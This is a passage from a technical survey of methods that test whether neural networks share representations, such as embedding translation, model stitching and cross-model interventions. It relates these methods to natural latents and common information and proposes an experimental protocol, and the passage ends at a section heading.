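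Success on new texts is stronger evidence of shared information than a score on fixed stimuli, because a translator has to get each text right individually, including texts it was not fitted to. A network that gave each text a random serial number would fail this test despite its high mutual information with other networks, because no translator could work out a new text's number. A good translator also lets a researcher use one encoder's readouts with another. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) fitted linear maps between five embedding models using unrelated text, such as Wikipedia articles and film reviews. Classifiers trained on one model's embeddings worked well on another's translated embeddings, although these maps, unlike vec2vec, used matched examples.

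However, both encoders read the same text, so successful translation doesn't test redundancy in the environment. A high similarity score between networks shown the same photographs has the same limitation.

### Later tests of translation

Jha and colleagues trained each translator from several starting points and kept the best, because adversarial training is unstable. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* points out that someone without matched examples can't tell which run is best, so it reports averages over runs. It measures the share of candidates that lie closer to a translated embedding than the correct match does, which is 0% for a perfect translator and 50% for guessing. Over ten pairs of text encoders, vec2vec averaged 41%.

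The finding held up better than the original method. On the same pairs, a simpler linear method, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), averaged 0.03%, and the method in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* averaged 0.00%. The latter can only rotate the embeddings, which leaves all distances unchanged, so these encoders must arrange texts in very similar ways.

The garden example shows how translation can fail even when networks share information. Suppose one network encodes (3s, u₁) and the other (s, 3u₁), and a researcher has activations from both but doesn't know which photographs produced them. The first network's activations form the corners of a rectangle three times as wide as it is tall, and the second's form the same rectangle standing on its end. A quarter turn fits one exactly onto the other and satisfies all four of vec2vec's losses, but it maps the first network's weather coordinate to the second's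 cat coordinate, so every sunny photograph is translated as one with a cat.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* describes the general problem that the averages and covariances of unmatched data can't determine the rotation between two representations if, in each, every direction has the same variance and the directions are uncorrelated. Finer structure, such as how often each combination of features occurs, can determine it. For example, if it were sunny on 70% of days and the cat came out on 20%, independently of the weather, the four combinations would have frequencies of 56%, 24%, 14% and 6%, and a researcher could match them across the two representations by frequency alone. Successful translation without matched examples therefore shows that the encoders share much of this finer structure, but failure doesn't show that they contain different information.

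Translating between images and captions comes closer to testing redundancy. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* tried this with seven vision models and three language models. Its method sorts each model's embeddings into 30 clusters and pairs the clusters to maximise the CKA between their centres. It then alternates between matching individual embeddings and finding the best rotation.

On COCO, about 15% of candidates lay closer than the correct match, compared with 0.06% for CLIP, which was trained on 400 million matched examples. When the images and captions used for fitting came from different collections, the figure was 24%. When the translation was used to classify photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, the correct name was among the five closest for 26.5% of photographs, compared with 5% for guessing. These results show that the models share broad categories and types of scene, but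 not that they share finer detail.

CKA predicted where translation would work, explaining 69% of the variation in success across pairs of models from fields such as medicine, chemistry and astronomy. This makes a high score more useful than a mere description of the stimuli, although part of the relationship is built in because the method uses CKA to pair the clusters. Calculating CKA between the models themselves also requires matched examples, so someone without them can't use it to predict success.

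*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* obtained better translations by training its text model on pairs of texts that describe the same scene. After translation, the correct name was among the closest five for 64% of photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, compared with 56% for the best previous result with a language model. Training on such pairs rewards a network for representing only what the two texts share. A model trained to predict the next word in the same texts needed 42 times as many examples to reach the same mKNN with DINOv2. This fits the natural abstraction hypothesis better than most of the evidence from similarity scores, because the paired texts were chosen to share little except the scene. However, people chose what the texts mention, as they do with captions.

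Researchers have also translated between different people's brain responses. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) applied mini-vec2vec to responses to photographs, without using information about which responses belonged to the same photograph. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* reports that, over 56 pairings of people from the Natural Scenes Dataset, this approach ranked about 3.5% of candidates above the correct match.

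### Stitching two networks together

Translation doesn't show whether a network uses the information in its activations. In the garden's fourth comparison, both networks have the layer (s, u₁), so copying the activations would be a perfect translation, but one network's output depends on the weather and the other's depends on the cat.

Stitching tests whether one network's later layers can use another network's representations. A researcher joins the layers of network A up to some point to the layers of network B after that point, using a small trainable layer called the stitch. The researcher keeps both networks fixed and trains the stitch so that the combined network performs a task. If the combined network is at least as accurate as B, the researcher calls A and B compatible at that layer.

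Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak developed it into a general way of comparing networks in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021). They argued that it has advantages over scores such as CKA, and they kept the stitch simple so that it would align the representations without improving them. Stitching solves one problem with CKA. A stitch from (3s, u₁) to (s, 3u₁) only has to rescale the two units, so the difference in variance that lowered CKA to 0.22 doesn't matter. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proves that the similarity between two networks' tables of inner products can bound the error after stitching.

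The opposite inference, from successful stitching to shared information, is less safe. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained one network to recognise plain patches of colour and another to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale. They assigned each colour to a digit, then stitched the colour network's early layers to the digit network's later layers, training and testing the stitch only on coloured patches. The combined network was 100% accurate at every layer they tried, although the patches contained no digits. The digit network was 99% accurate on its own task.

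Smith and colleagues then tried stitching without a first network. They generated ten random vectors, added noise to make a cluster around each, and stitched these clusters into an image classifier trained on ImageNet. When they did this at the fourth block of layers or later, the classifier sorted the noise into its clusters with 100% accuracy. Stitching worked poorly before either of the first two blocks, where accuracy was below 5%, compared with 76% for the classifier on real photographs.

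A stitch can succeed like this because a linear map is flexible enough to relabel a small number of clusters. Let m₁ to m₁₀ be the centres of the first network's ten clusters, and t₁ to t₁₀ be activations that the second network classifies as the digits 0 to 9. If the ten centres are linearly independent, as random vectors in a large layer almost always are, there is a matrix S with

S mᵢ = tᵢ for every i.

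This only requires that the clusters can be told apart. When Smith and colleagues added enough noise for the clusters to overlap, accuracy fell. In another test, they stitched a digit network to itself and trained the stitch to shift every label by one, so that the network would classify a picture of a 7 as an 8. This also worked, especially in later layers, even though a network must represent a 7 and an 8 differently to tell them apart.

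Stitching fails in the same way in the garden's fourth comparison. Suppose the early layers come from the network that reports the weather, and the later layers from the network that reports the cat. If the task is to report the weather, the stitch learns to swap the two units, so the later layers report the weather instead of the cat. If the task is to report the cat, the stitch just copies the units, which works because the first network stores the cat without using it. The combined network is 100% accurate on either task, so stitching doesn't reveal that the original networks use different variables.

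Earlier work had shown signs of this problem. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that a late layer of one image network could often be stitched to a much earlier layer of another. They suggested that stitches produce activations that give the right output without matching those the later layers normally receive.

A stricter version of stitching might reduce the problem. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that Smith and colleagues got their results because ordinary stitching does not account for each network's invariances, the changes to an input that make no difference to the network. For instance, changing the background colour may make no difference to a network that recognises digits. In the paper's view, matching only the outputs is too weak a requirement and matching only the activations at the stitch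 is too strict. It proposes training the stitch so that the later layers' activations, as well as their output, resemble what they normally produce.

Another safeguard is to test the combined network on inputs where the cues conflict. A stitch that learned to replace digits with colours should fail on digits with random background colours.

### Changing one variable across networks

An intervention tests a more specific prediction. Suppose one network has counted three objects and another has counted seven. If both store the count in a corresponding way, replacing the first network's count with the second's should make the first network behave as if it had counted seven objects.

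Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, developed a method for doing this. Let h_B be network B's activations on one input and h_A be network A's activations on another. The method learns a matrix for each network, Q_A and Q_B, which rotates and rescales the activations so that the variable of interest occupies the same few coordinates in both. A further matrix D selects those coordinates. The changed activations of B are

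h_B′ = Q_B⁻¹ [(I − D) Q_B h_B + D Q_A h_A].

The selected coordinates come from A and the rest stay as they were in B. B's later layers then run on h_B′, and the score is the share of new interventions after which B's output matches the prediction. The method also swaps values from B into A and within each network, and Grant reports the score for the direction that works worst.

In Grant's main task, networks read a sequence with between 1 and 20 objects, waited for a signal, and produced the same number of responses. Grant compared only networks that exceeded 99.99% accuracy. The interventions transferred well between recurrent networks trained from different starting points, at both the input and hidden layers. But RSA was low at the input layer, so it missed a correspondence that the interventions revealed.

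Grant found the opposite when comparing recurrent networks with transformers. CKA and RSA suggested that their hidden layers were fairly similar, but the interventions rarely had the predicted effect. Earlier work had shown that a recurrent network carries the count forward from one step to the next, while these transformers recompute it at every step from the earlier part of the sequence. Replacing a transformer's count at one step therefore has little effect on later steps. Both kinds of network represent the count and can produce the right answer, but the activations that represent the count have different causal roles.

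Interventions were also a stricter test than stitching. When Grant limited how many dimensions each method could use, interventions between recurrent networks needed about four, while stitching was almost perfect with two. A stitch replaces all the later layers' input, so it needs only one workable set of activations for each answer. It can also use information in the first network that doesn't affect that network's own output.

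Grant made a comparison that bears more directly on the convergence claim. He trained recurrent networks on three versions of the task, in which the number of responses had to equal the count, the remainder after dividing the count by four, or the count rounded to the nearest multiple of three. He could find a number variable in each network, but it didn't transfer fully between networks trained on different versions. Like the experiments that varied a label but not the inputs, this suggests the task affects how a network represents a variable. But the method can only rotate and rescale representations, so two networks could store the same count on differently curved scales and still fail the test.

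In the fourth comparison of the garden example, an intervention can reveal a difference between the networks that translation and stitching miss. The researcher first matches the two layers on ordinary photographs, which gives a map that copies each unit. They then change the weather represented in both layers, and only the first network's output changes.

To test whether both networks use the weather, the researcher has to identify the weather in each network before looking at its effects on the output. If the researcher instead learned the map by looking for interventions that change the outputs, as Grant's method does, the map could match the first network's weather with the second network's cat. Replacing the cat with the weather would then make the second network give the first network's answer every time. Swaps within each network would also succeed, and the map is only a rotation or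 reflection, so none of the method's restrictions rules out this match.

### Interventions in language models

Two 2026 studies tried to transfer activations between language models, with mostly negative results. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) trained a network to translate activations between three pairs of models. For new questions, the receiving model's activation closest to the translated one belonged to the correct question 45–50% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. He then inserted the translated activations into the receiving model as it generated text, and checked whether the text resembled the original question more than it resembled the other candidates.

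This succeeded in 7 of 30 trials for activations sent from Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini, compared with none when he inserted the activations for a different question. It never succeeded for the two pairs in which Mistral-7B received the activations, although translation had worked just as well for them. This is good evidence that accurate translation is not enough to change a model's output in the predicted way. The evidence about how often such transfers fail is weak, because the successful result only just reached statistical significance and both failures involved the same receiving model.

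In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) gave the same multi-step reasoning question to two models from one family, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. A linear map translated the smaller model's activations into the larger model's space with a cosine similarity of about 0.97, after adjusting for length. They then inserted the translated activations into one layer of the larger model.

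| Activations in the larger model's layer | Outputs containing the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Its own | 8.8% |
| Its own, plus a small amount of the translated activations | 9.3% |
| Translated activations only | 0.3% |
| Translated activations, rescaled to the usual length | 0.8% |
| Random activations of the usual length | 0% |

The difference between the first two rows was not statistically significant. The lack of improvement is unsurprising because the larger model had already processed the question, so the smaller one may have added no useful information. Giving the larger model text from the smaller one didn't help either. The worse performance in the third and fourth rows is more informative, because it shows that activations can closely match the model's own and still fail to replace them.

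The cosine similarity of 0.97 overstates the match. The part of the translated vector perpendicular to the target is about a quarter as long as the whole vector, and later layers may depend on the information lost there. Two networks can likewise have a high CKA despite differences that later layers may depend on.

### Activations outside their usual range

An intervention can produce activations that never occur when the network runs normally. It may then fail only because those activations disrupt the later layers, or succeed through a route in the network that ordinary inputs don't use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) studies this problem.

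Both language-model experiments ran into this problem. Zhang and Xin's translated activations had an average length of 0.85 before rescaling, while the receiving model's own activations averaged about 69. Cárdenas Piepereit initially inserted activations at the first position in the text, where language models often have a few extremely large values, and found that this ruined all the text the model generated afterwards. Such values can also distort similarity scores. The CKA between the middle layers of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 was about 0.8 when both models had random weights but only about 0.01 after training, whereas mKNN was several times higher after training.

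The problem can arise even when the activations have a normal length. Suppose the cat comes out exactly when it is sunny. The layer (s, u₁) then takes only the values (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Changing the weather alone gives (−1, 1), which no photograph produces. An output that reads s and one that reads the average of s and u₁ would agree on every photograph but respond differently to this intervention. The intervention reveals a real difference between the networks, but that difference doesn't affect their behavior in this environment. The weather and the cat are also the same natural latent here, so an intervention on that latent should change both units together.

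Control experiments can rule out some of these explanations. Zhang and Xin put the larger model's own activations back through the same procedure, and its accuracy didn't change, so the procedure itself was harmless. Grant tested a more direct remedy, a penalty that keeps changed activations close to those the network has produced when the variable really had the intended value. He designed it for comparisons with brains, where researchers can often record activity but not change it. In a simulation with artificial networks, it worked better than stitching when one network could be observed but not altered during training. Grant acknowledges that his method can't guarantee that an intervention leaves out all irrelevant activity.

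### Duplicated coding inside a network

Researchers also measure causal importance by disabling parts of a network. These experiments are easy to misread as evidence about natural latents, because researchers often use "redundancy" to mean that several parts of a network carry the same information. The redundancy condition for natural latents concerns parts of the environment instead.

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) recorded how strongly each attention head (a component that gathers information from earlier words) responded while language models from several families each wrote 100 tokens, or word pieces. They then estimated how much information each pair of heads duplicated and how much was synergistic, meaning available only from both heads together. Heads in the early and late layers mostly duplicated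 one another, while those in the middle layers were mostly synergistic.

They then added noise to a quarter of the heads and tested the models on mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the most synergistic heads and least when it was in the heads with the most duplicated coding. The synergistic heads were concentrated in the middle layers, so some of this difference may be due to their position rather than their synergy.

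Duplicated information can still be important. Suppose a layer contains (u₁, u₁, s), and the network reports the cat by adding the first two units and checking whether the total is positive. The output depends entirely on the cat, but disabling either copy of u₁ doesn't change the answer, while disabling both destroys it. The example also shows that information can be duplicated inside the network without being redundant in the environment, since the cat is not redundant in the garden.

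Conversely, the weather is redundant in the garden, but a network can encode it without redundancy. In the layer (u₁, s·u₁), only the two units together reveal the weather, so disabling either one makes it unrecoverable. To measure the causal role of the weather or the cat, a researcher has to change that variable in every unit that helps encode it. Adding noise to selected heads doesn't do this, and the strength of a head's response doesn't identify which variables it carries.

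## Experiments that would test for natural latents directly

A direct test of the natural abstraction hypothesis has to measure whether a variable is redundant across the environment and whether it explains why the parts of the environment depend on each other. An intervention can show that two networks use a variable in the same way, but not that the variable has either property. A theorem by Wentworth and Lorell shows why a test must measure both and predicts what a second network should contain.

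### Why a mediator determines anything redundant

Suppose a variable M satisfies the mediation condition over X₁ and X₂, and a variable Z satisfies the redundancy condition, so that Z = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Wentworth and Lorell prove that M determines Z. In the two-part case, X₁ and X₂ are independent given M, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But both equal Z, and independent variables can always be equal only if neither varies. Z therefore has only one possible value given M.

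This is why two natural latents over the same parts determine each other, even when different networks contain them. Only natural latents have this guarantee. A network could use all of X₁ or all of X₂ as its mediator, so a variable that every mediator determines must be one that each part determines on its own.

Real variables meet the conditions only approximately, so an experimenter needs to know how the errors add up. The information about Z that M leaves out can be split in two:

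H(Z | M) = H(Z | M, X₁) + I(Z; X₁ | M).

The first term is at most H(Z | X₁), the redundancy error for the first part. The second is at most I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(Z | X₂), because Z can reveal more about X₁ than X₂ does only if X₂ fails to determine Z. Therefore

H(Z | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(Z | X₁) + H(Z | X₂).

The first term on the right is the mediation error, the dependence between the parts that M leaves unexplained.

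Wentworth and Lorell's worked example is a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Someone flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and these two batches are the parts. The bias is M, which mediates exactly because the flips are independent once the bias is known. Z is the median of the first batch, which amounts to whether heads or tails came up more often. The first batch determines Z exactly and the second nearly does, since the two medians differ only about 2% of the time. The redundancy error is 0.058 bits. Someone who knows the bias is missing at most about 0.12 bits about Z if we count this error for both batches, or 0.058 bits if we count it only for the second batch, where it arises. The true figure is about 0.04 bits.

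The median is not a natural latent, because it explains little of what the batches share. Knowing that heads were more common leaves open whether the coin lands heads 55% or 95% of the time. A finer variable explains more, but the second batch determines it less reliably. Suppose Z is the share of heads in the first batch, grouped into equal ranges. With two ranges, Z is the median variable. The batches share about 3.9 bits of information.

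| Number of ranges | Redundancy error (bits) | Dependence left unexplained (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 1.0 |

An experimenter who reported only the redundancy error could make it as small as they liked by choosing a cruder variable.

### Common information

Information theorists studied the two conditions separately long before anyone applied them to concepts. In 1973, Peter Gács and János Körner asked how much two observers can agree on with certainty when each sees only one part. Their common information is the entropy of the largest variable that both parts determine:

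C_GK = max H(Z), where Z = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

In 1975, Aaron Wyner asked how much it takes to explain the dependence between the parts completely. Wyner's common information is

C_W = min I(X₁, X₂; M), where M satisfies the mediation condition.

*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) matches these quantities to the redundancy and mediation conditions. The mutual information of the parts always lies between them:

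C_GK ≤ I(X₁; X₂) ≤ C_W.

For any Z that each part determines on its own, I(X₁; X₂) = H(Z) + I(X₁; X₂ | Z). H(Z) therefore equals the mutual information exactly when the last term is zero, which is the mediation condition. So an exact natural latent exists exactly when the Gács–Körner common information equals the mutual information, and Wyner's common information then has the same value.

| Parts | Gács–Körner (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Wyner (bits) |
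|---|---|---|---|
| The two garden photographs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two bits that agree nine times in ten | 0 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Two bits that agree three times in four | 0 | 0.19 | 0.61 |

A little noise can break the equality between mutual information and Gács–Körner common information. Suppose two bits always agree, and then one of them is replaced with a fresh coin toss one time in a hundred. The mutual information falls only from 1 bit to 0.955, but the Gács–Körner common information falls from 1 bit to 0, because every combination of values can now occur. An experiment on real data will almost never find an exact natural latent, so it has to measure how large the errors are.

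### A protocol in six steps

The theorem applies to learners that explain the dependence between the parts, so the networks need a training task that rewards doing so. Suppose two cameras photograph the garden from opposite ends. Network A learns to predict the western photograph from the eastern one, and network B, which has a different design, does the reverse. If a layer of A keeps everything that the eastern photograph reveals about the western one, that layer satisfies the mediation condition. The experimenter suspects that one direction in A's activations tracks the weather, and wants to know whether it is a natural latent that B shares.

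| Step | Control | Failing result | Rival explanation removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose separate parts | Pair photographs from different days | Real pairs are no more closely related than mismatched ones | The networks agree because they received the same input |
| 2. Predict the candidate from each part alone | Do the same for something only one camera can see, such as the cat | Prediction from either part is little better than guessing | The candidate is a detail private to one part |
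| 3. Test whether one part still helps predict the other | Swap photographs between days with the same candidate value | The real partner helps more than the swapped one | The candidate is only a fragment of what the parts share |
| 4. Predict the candidate from network B | Fit the same readout to an untrained copy of B and to the raw photographs | The trained network gives no better predictions | The readout computed the candidate itself |
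| 5. Intervene on the candidate in both networks | Make changes of the same size in other directions | Only one network's predictions change as expected | A network carries the variable without using it |
| 6. Repeat with new stimuli and different learners | Train the same learners where the candidate is not redundant | The candidate appears only in similar learners, or appears just as often without redundancy | Shared design, data or objectives produced the match |

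The experimenter should settle the choice of parts in step 1 before examining either network, since many variables are redundant over some choice of parts. The parts can be distant patches of a scene, separate times or different sensors, as long as nothing incidental links them. Two patches of one photograph, for example, share the camera's colour settings. Separate times suit a system that loses most information about its earlier state but conserves some of it. Wentworth and Lorell expect the conserved component to be an approximate natural latent between the earlier and later states if the delay is long enough. They also recommend grouping many small observations into a few large parts, because their error bounds grow with the number of parts. One roll of a die reveals little about its bias, but two batches of 500 rolls give nearly the same estimate of it.

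For step 2, the experimenter trains a predictor q that receives one photograph and gives a probability to each value of the candidate Z. Its average log loss on new photographs, or cross-entropy, can't be lower than the redundancy error, apart from sampling error:

E[−log₂ q(Z | Xᵢ)] ≥ H(Z | Xᵢ).

A loss of 0.05 bits therefore means that the redundancy error is at most 0.05 bits. A high loss is less conclusive because a better predictor might succeed, so the experimenter should check that the same kind of predictor can recover something both cameras plainly show. The candidate also needs a limited number of values, so the experimenter must round a continuous activation. The experimenter must also compare the loss with the candidate's entropy. A bit that is on once in a thousand photographs has an entropy of only 0.011 bits, so its redundancy error would be tiny even if neither photograph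 revealed anything about it.

In step 3, the experimenter predicts features of the western photograph from the candidate alone, and then from the candidate and the eastern photograph together. Swapping eastern photographs between days with the same candidate value preserves everything the candidate explains and breaks any other link between the cameras. If real partners still give better predictions than swapped ones, the candidate fails the mediation condition. If they don't, mediation may hold, or the predictor may be too weak to find the remaining dependence. The experimenter can check the test's sensitivity by placing an object, such as the gate, where both cameras can see it, and confirming that the test detects it. When the test finds a leftover link, the experimenter can add the variable behind it to the candidate and start again, since the natural latent may combine several familiar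 variables.

In step 4, a powerful enough decoder would recover the weather from almost any network that receives the western photograph, even an untrained one. So the experimenter has to use a simple readout and show that training made the weather easier to read. A negative result counts against convergence only if B predicts the eastern photograph well. A network that learns only to predict a label may never represent the shared variable, as the experiments by Tjandrasuwita and colleagues suggest.

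The interventions in step 5 should use the directions found in steps 2 and 4, without adjusting them to produce the desired outputs. Changing A's activations from sunny to dull should remove the shadows from its predicted western photograph and leave the other contents in place. The corresponding change in B should do the same to the predicted eastern photograph.

In step 6, the experimenter varies the learners' architecture, objective and sensors one at a time. For instance, a network that receives sound from a microphone in the garden could be tested on whether it represents rain. New stimuli should include cases that separate the weather from whatever usually accompanies it, such as a cat out in the rain. The most informative control is again an environment without redundancy, in which each western photograph comes from an unrelated day but the weather is just as useful for the task. If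 the networks represent the weather just as often in this environment, redundancy did not cause them to represent it.

A variable that passes steps 4 to 6 but fails step 2 would show that learners can converge on something that isn't a natural latent, as with the players who learn to distinguish the top of the grid from the bottom. If a variable passes the first three steps but can't be found in capable predictors, the environment would support an abstraction that those predictors haven't learned. That would be stronger evidence against the convergence claim than any low similarity score.

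### What researchers have tried

Wentworth's early work began with the environment, as the protocol does. In an update on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he reports that he had a working method for computing the abstractions of linear systems and hoped to extend it to chaotic ones by treating small regions as linear. This failed because the information that chaos destroys depends on where the system goes after it leaves the region. Brute-force computation was also impractical, because it requires integrals over enormous numbers of noise variables.

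Wentworth turned to theory and proved what he calls the Telephone Theorem. As information passes through more and more intermediate parts of a system, it is either conserved perfectly or lost completely in the limit, and only quantities that are exactly equal in different parts can conserve it. An experimenter can look for such quantities by solving equations, which is much easier than computing the integrals. But the theorem describes a limit, and a real experiment has a finite number of parts, all with some noise. At the time of the update, Wentworth hoped to write a program that would take a simulation and return its natural abstractions. He had not yet tested any trained network against them.

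A forum commenter proposed training a network to find the latents instead. The network would receive a set of variables, such as the cells of a simulated magnet or the pixels of cat pictures, and output a summary Λ. The loss would penalise any dependence that remains between the variables once Λ is known, and any unnecessary information in Λ. Researchers could then compare these summaries with those that other networks or human scientists use. The commenter expected that ordinary networks would usually have to solve several tasks on the same data before they learned all of the latents.

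This loss rewards mediation and small summaries, so minimizing it should give something like Wyner's minimum. If an exact natural latent exists, the theorem implies that it is the smallest mediator, and perfect training would find it. But training returns a summary even when no good natural latent exists, so the experimenter would still have to test redundancy afterwards. For example, when two bits agree nine times in ten, the best exact mediator carries 0.87 bits of information about them, although they share only 0.53. *Learning with Succinct Common Representation Based on Wyner's Common Information* (2019) had already used a related principle to model two kinds of data joined by the most succinct bottleneck possible.

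Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2022) approached the problem through redundancy in *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*. An autoencoder compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Theirs takes two views and divides its code into a common part and one private part per view. Each view has its own encoder, and a penalty makes the two encoders agree on the common part. Training penalizes information in the private parts more heavily, which encourages the network to put anything shared in the common part. Training also takes the common part from one view chosen at random, so either view alone has to be enough to produce it.

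The test used pairs of computer-generated scenes. The two scenes in a pair showed an object of the same shape and size from the same angle, but had independent colours for the object, floor and wall. The table shows how much information a decoder could recover about each property.

| Property | Total (bits) | From the common code (bits) | From the private code (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 3.00 | 2.73 | 0.19 |
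| Shape | 2.00 | 1.98 | 0.37 |
| Viewing angle | 3.91 | 3.83 | 0.19 |
| Each of the three colours | 3.32 | 0 | 3.31 |

The network separated the shared properties from the private ones nearly completely, although Kleinman and colleagues did not tell it which were shared. In another test, the two views were handwritten digits of the same class, each rotated by a random amount. The common code captured the class and the private code captured the rotation. A contrastive network trained on the same pairs kept the class but discarded the rotation. With animated characters, the estimated information common to two frames generally fell as the delay between them grew. It rose again at the last frame, perhaps because many characters returned close to their starting positions.

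These are the clearest demonstrations that a network can extract a redundant variable from images. Kleinman and colleagues chose the private properties independently, so the shared ones together formed a natural latent by construction, and the experiment didn't need to test mediation. An experiment on natural data would need to test it. They also designed the loss to separate shared from private information, so the results don't show that ordinary networks make the same separation. The estimate of common information is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true amount. If the encoders had to agree perfectly, the average code would be a deterministic function of either view, and the slightest noise could again leave nothing in common. The method is useful on real data because the penalty allows small disagreements.

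More recent work supplies other parts of the protocol. *Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025) proves that both kinds of common information can be computed from features learned separately for each part, provided that the features keep all of the dependence between the parts. Researchers could therefore use activations instead of raw photographs, but only after checking that the networks had kept all of that dependence. In *Lossy Common Information in a Learnable Gray-Wyner Network*, de Andrade, Harell and Bajić (2026) trained a compression system with one channel for information that several vision tasks share and separate channels for the rest. This system isolates information common to tasks, which can differ from information common to parts of the environment.

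*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) recovers candidate high-level variables from a network's activations without an expert proposing them first. In a small network trained to judge divisibility, one recovered variable had an average correlation of 0.80 with a concept that the researchers thought the network might use. Two other concepts had agreement scores of 0.55 and 0.32, compared with at most 0.14 for the negative controls. The paper leaves to future work whether changing the recovered variables would reliably control a network's output, and it doesn't examine whether the variables are redundant in an environment.

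A quick way to screen a data set is to look for three variables such that knowing any one of them makes the other two independent. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) suggests this test, and a commenter there gives an example. A cold room may fog a mirror and give someone goose pimples. The temperature explains why the two signs occur together. If they almost always do, then after seeing one, seeing the other adds little information about the temperature. Neither sign reveals the exact temperature, so the temperature is what the post calls a stochastic natural latent. Each sign does nearly determine another variable, which is whether the room is cold enough to produce them.

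The post tries to prove that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, such a coarser variable also exists, with errors of a similar size. This matters for step 2, the search for a variable that each part determines. Alfred and Jeremy, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, found a fatal flaw in the original proof after about 20 hours of work on it. A new proof followed in August 2026.

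None of these studies applies all six steps to a single variable. The autoencoder experiments test redundancy, but not what ordinary networks learn. The interventions in earlier experiments moved variables between networks without measuring whether those variables were redundant in the environment.

### Whether natural latents exist in noisy data

The most basic worry is that the protocol may have nothing to find. If two measurements follow a joint normal distribution and are not perfectly correlated, no variable except a constant satisfies the redundancy condition exactly. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) works out how close an approximate latent can come. It measures redundancy error as the information that one part adds about Z for someone who already knows the other part. For any variable and any two parts, these errors obey

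I(Z; X₂ | X₁) + I(Z; X₁ | X₂) = [I(X₁, X₂; Z) − I(X₁; X₂)] + I(X₁; X₂ | Z).

The last term is the mediation error, and the term in brackets is the information the variable carries beyond what the parts share. A variable that explains all the dependence has a mediation error of zero, but it usually has to carry extra information, which appears as redundancy error. For normally distributed measurements with a positive correlation ρ, the redundancy error of such a variable averages at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits per part. This bound approaches half a bit as the measurements become almost identical. The bias of a coin or die gives the same half bit, because a second batch of the same size always halves the remaining variance in the estimate.

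Allowing some mediation error reduces the problem, and the errors that remain are smaller relative to the shared information when the parts are more closely related. At a correlation of 0.99, the measurements share 2.8 bits, and the best compromise has errors of about 0.2 bits, or 7% of the shared information. At a correlation of 0.5, they share only 0.21 bits, and the best compromise has errors of 0.085 bits, or 41%. Useful natural latents are therefore still possible despite noise, but we should expect them only between parts that share a lot of information. Before examining any network, an experimenter can estimate the mutual information of the parts and drop pairs that share too little.

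The post also predicts that the best shared variable over many features keeps those that overlap strongly between the parts and discards those that overlap weakly. If correlations weaken with distance, networks that relate increasingly distant parts should lose features one at a time, instead of representing all of them more vaguely. The post suggests testing this on trained networks. This prediction is more specific than the prediction that similarity scores will rise.

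Some ordinary concepts may not correspond to any natural latent. One forum commenter points out that "behind" implies a viewpoint, "contaminate" implies someone with preferences, and "salient" implies someone whose attention can be drawn. Millidge (2021), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, defines an abstraction as a small set of summaries for answering particular questions, and argues that its quality depends entirely on those questions. For example, a frictionless model of a sliding block is useful for predicting the block's speed but not how warm it gets.

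These points limit the hypothesis more than they refute it. The definition of a natural latent already fixes the questions, which are whatever one part of the environment can reveal about another. Millidge also expects many systems to have abstractions that serve many different questions, because random interactions preserve some kinds of information and erase others. Researchers could estimate how many human concepts are like temperature and how many are like "salient" by running the first three steps on a large sample of ordinary words. They should choose the words in advance to avoid picking only the concepts most likely to pass.

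### Whether there are too many

The opposite worry is that natural latents are too common. Photographs of dogs might have "dog" as a natural latent, and photographs of grey dogs with three legs would have "grey dog with three legs". Twenty dogs can form more than a million groups of two or more, and the dogs in any of these groups may have something in common besides being dogs. No learner could represent a separate latent for each group, so the theory seems to need another principle to predict which latents a learner will represent.

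The theorem removes part of the difficulty, because all exact natural latents over a fixed choice of parts determine one another, so there is only one, apart from relabelling. The excess latents come from the freedom to choose the parts. The usual reply is that some latents are natural over far larger regions of the world than others. "Dog" relates observations across many places and times, while the features that one small group happens to share are useful in few of them, so a learner with limited capacity should favour "dog".

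That reply is plausible but adds a claim that the theorem doesn't prove. An experimenter could test that claim by ranking variables by how many pairs of parts they are redundant over and checking whether more networks learn the higher-ranked ones. The comparison would have to hold frequency and difficulty constant, since networks also tend to learn common and simple features. Until someone does this, the number of possible choices is mainly a statistical problem, because a researcher who tries a thousand ways of dividing up the environment will find some apparent natural latents by chance. This is another reason to fix the parts and the candidates before running the tests on new data.

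### Whether small differences in belief matter

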